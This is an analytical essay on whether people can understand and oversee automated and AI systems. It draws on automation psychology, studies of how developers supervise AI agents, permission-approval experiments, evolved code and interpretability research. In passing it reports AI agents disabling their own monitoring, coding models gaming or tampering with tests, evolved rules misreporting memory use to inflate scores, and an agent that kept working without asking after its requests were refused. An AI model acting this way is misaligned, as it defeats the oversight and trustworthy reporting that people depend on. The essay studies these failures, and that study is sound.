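The researchers defended giving up an understanding of Remy's rules in return for a clear statement of what those rules should achieve. Traditional methods give each computer simple rules, but nobody had stated what those rules were supposed to achieve for the network as a whole, and their combined effect was hard to predict. Balakrishnan said in MIT News' *A faster internet designed by computers* that people can think through what happens to one or two connections and design around that. Remy's trade is reasonable on a network whose range of conditions the designers know. Outside that range, the stated aim does not help them predict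 what the rules will do. All of these results came from simulations.

### What AI developers say about their own models

Developers of language models describe a similar lack of understanding on a much larger scale. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that nobody can explain precisely why a model picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He compared training to growing a plant on a trellis, because developers choose the network's general structure, the kind of data and the training method, but not the mechanisms that form inside. He wrote that developers therefore cannot meaningfully predict whether a model will act in harmful ways that nobody intended, and struggle to rule it out.

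Nobody programmed Linux to leave cores idle, so Amodei drew too sharp a contrast with language models when he said that ordinary software does things because a person specifically programmed them. But once the researchers had found the idle cores, they could trace the problem to an average and replace it. A language model has billions of numbers and usually no single line to correct, although researchers have made some progress in understanding how it works internally.

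Amodei also had reasons to emphasise the problem, since he was calling for more research in a field from which Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage. However, its competitor OpenAI has also reported unexpected behaviour in its systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and then restored some access. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the conduct of two of its agents.

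VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that September that AI's creators cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it. This is a journalists' summary, and full understanding is a demanding standard, which the programmers of Linux did not meet for their scheduler either.

Statements like these are also a poor measure of how much developers can predict. A more informative test would ask developers to write down what a system will do in a new situation, then score their answers. Brown and Young's work on maze networks came close to this, but used a formula instead of people to make the predictions. Its success suggests that prediction doesn't always require an explanation. But OpenAI's model failed on long, open-ended work, which is much harder to reduce to a formula than a maze.

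## How well do operators and users understand systems that act for them?

A system's designers can at least study its code and test it before anyone relies on it. The operators who monitor it and the users who give it tasks usually know less about it and may have to act within seconds. Psychologists were studying this problem in factories and cockpits decades before people began delegating tasks to language models.

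### Left with the hard cases

In an automated plant, a person sits in the control room in case something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement gives people the work they are least able to do. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the emergencies that nobody could work out how to automate.

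Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for these emergencies. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has spent a long time only watching may be inexperienced again. When that person has to take over, something is probably already wrong, so they need more skill than usual, as well as an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time.

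People have difficulty monitoring automated systems. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Because the computer works faster and uses more information than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that check is.

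Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. The X-15's pilots usually missed electronic failures for this reason. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. Other proposals were simulator training, a short period of manual control in each shift, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

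Bainbridge drew conclusions from other people's studies and did not test the argument as a whole. Some of the argument applies only to people who once did the job by hand. Still, a programmer who hands all the coding to an agent stops practising, much as a plant operator does when the plant is automated.

### Losing track of the mode

Many automatic systems have several modes, in which the same user action has different effects. *Behind Human Error*, in its chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, defines a mode error as doing something that would be right in one mode when the device is in another. The error requires both a machine with modes and a person who has lost track of the current one. An operator could make this error with the Kubernetes autoscaler by believing that it is "Off" and only suggesting new memory limits, when it is already applying them. Major Adams apparently made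 a similar error in the X-15, with an instrument that had two modes.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a 1993 report for NASA, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University combined two studies of how airline pilots work with the Flight Management System, one of the main automated systems in a modern cockpit. The first examined pilots' experiences with the system in operation. The second was an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and whether they knew what it was doing. Woods explains in the report that such research needs experienced people and realistic tasks, because simple laboratory problems can leave out the difficulties that matter.

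In "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", Sarter and Woods concluded that more capable and autonomous systems had created new kinds of mode error, and that designers were adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them. A system that changes modes by itself is especially confusing because the pilot has done nothing to serve as a reminder. Woods adds that badly designed technology tends to make extra demands when people are busiest and mistakes matter most.

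### Does a transparent model help people catch its mistakes?

One possible remedy is a system simple enough for its users to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed number and added the results. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. For each version, some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. With one exception, the experiments used flats for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so little differed between the groups except how the model was presented.

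The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice flats, all participants saw twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed their model no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

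The last two flats tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was priced $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula could see why the price was inflated, yet their own estimates stayed closer to it than those of participants who could not see the formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

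The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual flats, and their later experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual flats to some participants, and seeing the formula put them at essentially no disadvantage. Knowing how a model works is evidently a different skill from noticing a case it handles badly. Developers who read Linux's balancing rules knew how they worked but didn't notice the cases they handled badly.

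These participants were members of the public paid a few dollars for a short task. An engineer with several hours to look for faults might well make better use of a formula than they did. The researchers had also invented the flat with three bathrooms, and results for a real flat with two bathrooms and one bedroom were less consistent.

Later experiments extended the finding to explanations of individual answers. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper about supervising AI agents, summarises three. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with explanations that list how much each feature counted, but showing people comparable examples improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations increased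 reliance on both right and wrong answers, though people were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. In each case people needed something to compare with the answer, as the security staff in Wood and Rebera's example had when they looked at the video.

### What users of AI agents say they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they understand AI agents and decide what to let them do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to write a survey, which 115 people completed. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they did not. Almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

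Nobody tested the participants' understanding of agents, so neither figure measures it, and Salerno and colleagues note that people usually overrate their own understanding. The gap between the figures also doesn't show that the survey respondents knew more. They chose from a few prepared answers, whereas the interviewees typically talked for 30 to 45 minutes and had time to describe what they did not know. The samples differed too. For example, half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, but only 28% of the survey respondents did. Both groups were volunteers, whom the researchers found largely through professional contacts and, for the survey, online communities.

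In the same survey, 72 of 115 people (62.6%) doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. Since 84 had claimed full understanding, at least 41 of them must also have had this doubt. The interviews suggest this is because people tended to be confident about what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but much less sure how the agent decided what to do or when to ask permission.

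Another part of the survey asked 107 respondents about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee was debugging with an agent in a mode that required it to ask permission before acting. The interviewee refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Like a pilot who has lost track of an aircraft's mode, the interviewee no longer knew what the system was doing, despite knowing how they had set it.

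### How developers check an agent's work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu looked more closely at supervision. They interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they concern older agents. The developers mostly delegated small tasks.

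Developers mostly supervised the agent before it started or after it finished. Beforehand, they set limits, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided the job into pieces. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly.

Developers using coding agents had trouble at every stage. Agents missed requirements that seemed too obvious to mention, and developers could not tell in advance how much detail to give. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so they had to start again. Reviewing the code was difficult because they had not written it. One developer wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code set it. After each correction, developers also felt they had to review everything again, in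 case the agent had changed something else.

They dealt with this by taking four shortcuts, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Shortcut | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent followed the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover what matters |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | A serious mistake would stand out |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent is right where the developer cannot judge |

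Relying on tests is the most defensible of these shortcuts, provided that a person has checked the tests. Several developers set that condition themselves, and it matters because agents sometimes tamper with tests. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest, since it removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The study did not measure how many errors each shortcut let through.

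### How much people let agents do

Usage data record what people do, so they don't depend on people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and the use of its models in other companies' software. Half of Claude Code's turns, the periods between starting work and stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

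New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible because users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. But experienced users may simply have been attempting harder tasks.

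In other companies' software, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. People were less involved in the complex tasks, which are probably harder to check, much as Bainbridge would have expected. These figures rely on classifications by Anthropic's own model, which tended to overestimate human involvement.

A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction set off about ten actions. Sessions were more successful when users knew the subject well, with verified success rates of 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in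 software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

Users who understand a problem can apparently direct an agent well even if they cannot write the code. But a session counted as a verified success if there was evidence such as passing tests, saved work or a satisfied user, so one with an undiscovered fault could still count.

### Approval without understanding

Lumbroso argues that if a system asks people only to approve or reject an agent's output, someone who understands nothing about it can meet the requirement. Pressing a button takes no knowledge, but Lumbroso does not object to approval itself, because a one-word answer can follow careful thought if the approver has read the reasons. An approval is a rubber stamp when the person would have approved the request whatever it contained.

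An approval rate cannot show whether people understand the requests they approve. Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93% for Claude Code. Suppose 7 requests in every 100 are harmful. A careful user rejects those 7 and approves the other 93. A user who rejects 7 at random also approves 93, but on average stops only 7 × 0.07 = 0.49 of the harmful requests, or about one in fourteen of them.

A better test is whether people respond differently to requests that deserve different answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went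 beyond those tasks.

One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
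| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked, by any means | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who reviewed every action were selective. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, spending an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. For example, almost everyone allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group allowed 32% of the unrequested actions.

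Setting rules did not help much because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decisions. Most of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead because a person approved them. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control. The comparison between groups is less reliable than the other results because Yan added more people to the third group after the random assignment, and because no real money or messages were at stake.

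Lumbroso therefore shows that an approval step does not guarantee understanding, but people may still use one to stop some unwanted actions. An approver needs to know what the proposed action will do and whether it fits the task. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, whereas a programming agent may show a command whose effects the user cannot work out in the time available.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

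Dhanorkar and colleagues defend developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because someone who inspected everything would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. The case is easiest to judge with a simple formula:

expected benefit of a check = *p* × *d* × *L*

A check is worth making if its expected benefit, *p* × *d* × *L*, exceeds the burden of making it, where *p* is the chance that an action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the person would notice, and *L* is the loss that noticing in time would prevent.

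Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a user who spends 30 seconds checking it would notice half of all errors. If an error takes ten minutes to undo, the check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 600 = 3 seconds, so the user should skip it. If an error would destroy 40 hours of work, the same check saves an average of 12 minutes and is well worth making. A user who understands nothing about the request would notice no errors, so adding more approval steps would only waste that user's time, however serious the error.

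Users have good reason to check selectively when errors do little harm and can be reversed. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its models' actions in other companies' software appeared to be irreversible, and it argues against rules that would require approval for every action. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such rules. Some laws already require human oversight. Many users already check selectively. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

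But people can only do this well if they know which errors are reversible. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, which cannot damage a file. It can still expose private messages to an agent that might pass them on, and nobody can reverse that. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should state whether an action can be undone. Even then, a backup of a deleted file is little help if nobody notices the deletion until the backup has expired.

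Users also need a reasonable estimate of how often the system is wrong. Google's dashboard let job owners compare Autopilot's limits with their own for weeks, but someone who gives an agent an unfamiliar task has no such record. In practice, users may decide how much to check based on their deadlines instead. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the code, only testing whether it worked.

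Checking less may also make people worse at it. If Bainbridge is right about lost practice, a developer who stops reading routine changes will gradually become less likely to recognise a dangerous one, so *d* will fall even for the few actions they still check.

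## Can the reasons for a decision be read from inside the system?

Someone who no longer checks each action may still be able to examine the mechanism that chose it. Engineers can allow this by building the system from rules that people can read. If the system is already opaque, they can fit readable rules to its behaviour or study its network directly.

### Building something readable

The best-known case for readable systems is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and others making serious decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of adding an explanation to a model that nobody can follow. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always accurately describes how the model works.

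Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS derived from data on past cases. This model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
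- anyone with more than three.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models made errors at similar rates. Clerical mistakes are also less likely with the short model. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

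If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models necessarily perform worse, which is the main objection to using them. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data already consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them.

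Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that a short public rule can match a secret one, but not that it can match a neural network. Rudin also accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. Her argument is strongest where a few meaningful numbers describe each case.

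### AlphaEvolve

Scheduling in a data centre fits that description, since a job's needs and a machine's spare capacity are plain numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better code. It works as follows:

1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a function that scores any version of it.
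2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to a language model with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version, scores it, adds it to the database and starts again. Engineers can set easy tests first, so that bad versions drop out cheaply.

Google used this to improve the rule that its scheduler follows when it chooses a machine for a job. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take more jobs, even if it has idle processors, so those processors are stranded. For each machine that could run the job, the evolved rule computes

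*c* = processors needed ÷ processors free

*m* = memory needed ÷ memory free

priority = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest priority. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
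| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B comes last because the job would take half its processors but only an eighth of its memory, which brings it closer to having stranded memory. C ranks above A because the rule also prefers emptier machines. Anyone can work out this ranking from the formula, but not why preferring emptier machines suits Google's workloads. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such systems in general for producing working code without explaining why it works. Remy's designers had the same problem with its network rules.

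Google's engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator, tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it in all their data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad version could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

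Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural policy, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This supports Rudin, since Google apparently gave up nothing to get a readable rule. However, they give no figures for the neural policy, and the rule has only four inputs.

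### A shorter rule for a compiler

A better test is inlining, a compiler decision for which Google already had a neural policy. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying often makes the program larger, but it can make other code unnecessary. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, decides when to inline with a hand-written rule of 2,115 lines.

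Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for making programs smaller, starting from one that never inlined anything. The resulting 143-line rule reduced size by 8.79% on average across more than ten of Google's programs, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. This lead is small, and it means less because the network was two years old and had not been retrained, according to an earlier talk on the project (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025). But engineers also learned something from the rule that they could use elsewhere. It readily inlines functions that the program calls only once, because this removes both the call and the separate function.

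The drop from 2,115 lines to 143 overstates the gain in clarity, because LLVM's rule has a broader job. Chen and colleagues warn that a rule balancing size against speed might be longer. Speed was much harder to improve. Two searches that began from the never-inline rule failed to beat LLVM's. A third, which began from the best result of one of those searches and used a newer language model, produced programs that ran 0.61% faster. The researchers do not yet know when evolved code will do better than a neural policy.

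### Code that fits its tests too closely

People can read a rule and still not notice that it works only under the conditions of its tests. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models improve programs for graphics chips on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. A loop kept each new version only if it scored better on a fixed set of test configurations. Gallego then tried the final programs on a configuration the loop had not measured. Of 53 programs that had improved by at least 5% on the tests, 16 did not show the improvement on the new configuration.

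Nobody had asked the models to exploit the tests. In one task, the parameter *d* was 2 in every test. Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case", and the program's score rose to 8.14 times the original's. When *d* was 3, the score was 0.90 times the original's.

An engineer could spot the special case in that program at once, but another program had none. Opus had rewritten a routine that two of the second program's modes shared. The tested mode ran 2.1 times as fast as before, and the untested mode ran at about a third of its original speed. In the untested mode, the compiler inlined the routine 15 times instead of 3, and the chip ran out of its fastest storage. A reader could not have seen this in the code without knowing what the compiler would do with it.

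Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware was already near its limit, with no room for improvement. But four programs passed the final check only after the models had written special cases for it. The task descriptions had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the special cases disappeared.

Readable code made the failures easier to diagnose. Gallego could assign a cause to each of the 16, whereas Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to find out what their CoinRun character was pursuing. But Gallego knew where to look because a test outside the loop had failed. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) point out more generally in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that tests are evidence only as far as they cover the conditions that matter.

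Evolved code can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) evolved rules for what to discard when a cache, which keeps copies of data in fast memory, is full. Several rules, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of record-keeping per item but used up to 40, so the simulator let the cache hold more than its real capacity, which inflated the scores. The researchers also had a coding agent write ten rules. Four altered counters they should only have read, and one had a memory bug that testing never triggered.

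The researchers' remedy was a restricted programming language called Anvil, which has no direct memory access and no unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program is certain to finish and cannot corrupt memory, though it may still be a poor rule. Restrictions can also be too tight. When a language model could choose only among eight items that a first-in, first-out rule had already picked, it improved on that rule by at most 0.19%.

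An evolved rule may also suit only the workload it came from. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes eight cache rules, each evolved on one recording of real requests. Every rule matched or beat 14 established methods on its own recording. Across the whole collection of recordings, a rule beat all 14 methods on between 14% and 64% of them, depending on the rule. The researchers wanted specialised rules, so they do not count this as a failure, but an operator would need to notice when the workload had changed.

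### AI-written schedulers for Linux

Since version 6.12, Linux has let people load their own scheduler into a running machine. The kernel first checks that the code uses memory safely and will finish, and it can remove the scheduler if tasks stall. These safeguards make it fairly safe to test schedulers written by language models.

In 2025, AI coding agents were not very good at writing schedulers. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, asked Anthropic's Claude Code for a basic scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. Another produced only a pseudo-code outline, and the third produced a tool for observing a scheduler. The working scheduler did worse than EEVDF, Linux's default scheduler, on some workloads.

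The researchers then gave the agent measuring tools, a library of existing schedulers and automatic checks. With these, the agent got Linux to compile up to 1.79 times as fast as under EEVDF, but by choosing and configuring schedulers that people had written. When it wrote a new scheduler for batches of jobs, the average delay fell by 20%.

By November 2026 the results were much better. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generated schedulers for 120 combinations of machine, main program and competing work. All ran without manual corrections and beat EEVDF on the main program's speed or response time, by an average of 26.5%. The comparison favours the generated schedulers, because each had to suit only one combination, while EEVDF has to suit them all. Human-written schedulers still did better in some cases.

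A scheduler scored on one program's performance can also raise its score by starving the others. MorphSched therefore rejects any scheduler that slows the competing work by more than a set amount. In one test, the main program was the database Redis. The generated scheduler gave Redis a limited boost whenever it woke up, and gave the competing program a limited penalty when Redis had recently been active. The 99th-percentile response time fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, and the competing program kept 89.2% of its speed.

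That policy is easy to describe, and each generated scheduler has hundreds of lines, while the file that contains EEVDF has over 10,000. But nobody tested whether engineers could predict what the schedulers would do, and even a few short rules were enough to cause the Group Imbalance bug. Zhang and colleagues note that their checks don't prove the schedulers correct and that the schedulers would need longer stress tests before real use. A company that followed this approach would also have to understand a different scheduler for each combination of machine and workload.

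### Copying an opaque policy into a readable one

If a neural policy already works well, engineers can train a readable one to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that does this by producing a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree for a memory policy might first check whether a program is using more than 90% of its limit, and then whether its use is rising.

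The obvious approach is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them. But the tree will sometimes make a mistake, and the mistake may lead to a situation that the network never got into, for which the tree has no examples. A tree that errs on 1% of steps has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without an error (0.99²⁰⁰). VIPER therefore collects its examples from the situations that the tree itself reaches:

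1. Run the latest tree and record the states it visits. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.)
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the value of its best action minus the value of its worst. The values are the network's own estimates of future reward.
4. Fit a new tree to examples drawn from all rounds so far, choosing states with high weights more often.
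5. Repeat, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

The weights matter because a small tree cannot copy everything. Suppose a test visits 1,000 states. In 990 of them a wrong action loses 0.01 points, and in the other 10 it loses 10 points.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | All 10 critical states | 100 routine states |
| Agreement with the network | 99% | 90% |
| Points lost | 100 | 1 |

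Without weights, training would prefer tree A. With them, it prefers tree B.

VIPER's trees performed as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at playing two versions of the video game Pong. Because trees are simple, the researchers could also prove properties of them automatically, including that one tree would never lose a simplified Pong. For the full game, the tree received quantities such as the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the raw picture, so, like Rudin's models, it depended on someone first supplying meaningful features.

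The effect of a disagreement between the tree and the network depends on which one is in use. If engineers discard the network and run the tree, the tree is an exact account of the system, and disagreement matters only if the tree performs worse. If they keep the network and present the tree as its explanation, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. Tree B would give a false account of one decision in ten. Rudin makes this objection to every approximate explanation, arguing that if it is wrong 10% of the time and nobody knows which 10%, people cannot rely on it for any particular case. VIPER's weights can make this problem worse because they reduce agreement in routine states to improve it in critical ones.

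Even if an explanatory model gives the same answer as the original system in every case, it can reach those answers for different reasons. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximate model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. Similarly, the rules "go right" and "go to the coin" would have led to the same actions on every training level in CoinRun.

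### Explaining decisions through concepts

Some recent methods explain an opaque policy in terms that its operators already use. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) built one for computer networks and tested it on software that adjusts video quality, controls congestion and detects attacks. *Toward Trustworthy Learning Enabled Systems with Concept Based Explanations* outlines the basic method. A language model compiles a list of concepts, for example from survey articles, and operators can add their own. The model then describes many of the policy's inputs in terms of these concepts. The explainer uses these descriptions to learn which concepts an input contains and how they relate to the policy's decision.

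Agua's explanations matched the policies' outputs 93% to 99% of the time. At those rates, an explainer for a policy that, like VERA, makes 17,280 decisions a day would still fail to match about 170 to 1,200 of them. Even a good match does not establish that the policy uses the listed concepts. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that Agua assumes its list covers everything in the policy's reasoning and offers no way to check this. If the policy relies on a concept missing from the list, Agua may attribute the decision to a listed concept that usually occurs with the missing one. Operators can still use such explanations to decide what to investigate, and Patel and colleagues used theirs to debug unintended behaviour.

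### Maps of where a network is looking

Researchers can avoid the problem of imitation by examining the network itself. For networks that process images, a popular tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the output. Rudin objects that knowing the location doesn't explain how the network used the information there. In her example, two maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost the same, although one is meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute".

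Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that barely changed when the upper layers became random. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier.

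Other methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it explains a decision. More worryingly, the maps that failed looked convincing, because they highlighted the object's outline, which a person would expect the network to use.

### Features, circuits and interventions

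A more ambitious approach is to work out what the network's internal parts compute. A feature is something that the network's activity represents, such as a wheel or the location of a coin. A circuit is a group of connected parts that computes one feature from others. In one image classifier, researchers found a circuit that detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Researchers test such accounts with interventions, in which they change the activity inside the network and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. An edge detector's map cannot pass this test because nothing inside the network corresponds to it.

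In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied this approach to a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that the network controls sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network, whose activity forms 128 small grids that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these grids, activity was strong where the cheese was. Because this was only a correlation, they raised the activity at a different place in one of the grids, without changing the maze image, and the mouse often went there instead. They also recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity. The mouse then largely behaved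 as if the cheese did not exist.

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a new behaviour and then produced it. It also gives a partial answer that experiments on behaviour alone could not. The network had learned both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and which one prevailed depended on the maze.

But the control was incomplete. The mouse was easier to redirect to places near its usual route to the corner than to places far from it. Changing the 11 grids did not remove every trace of the cheese, because the network stored the cheese's location in more than one way. The researchers also knew what to look for, since a maze contains little besides walls, a mouse and cheese.

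### Does a single neuron mean anything?

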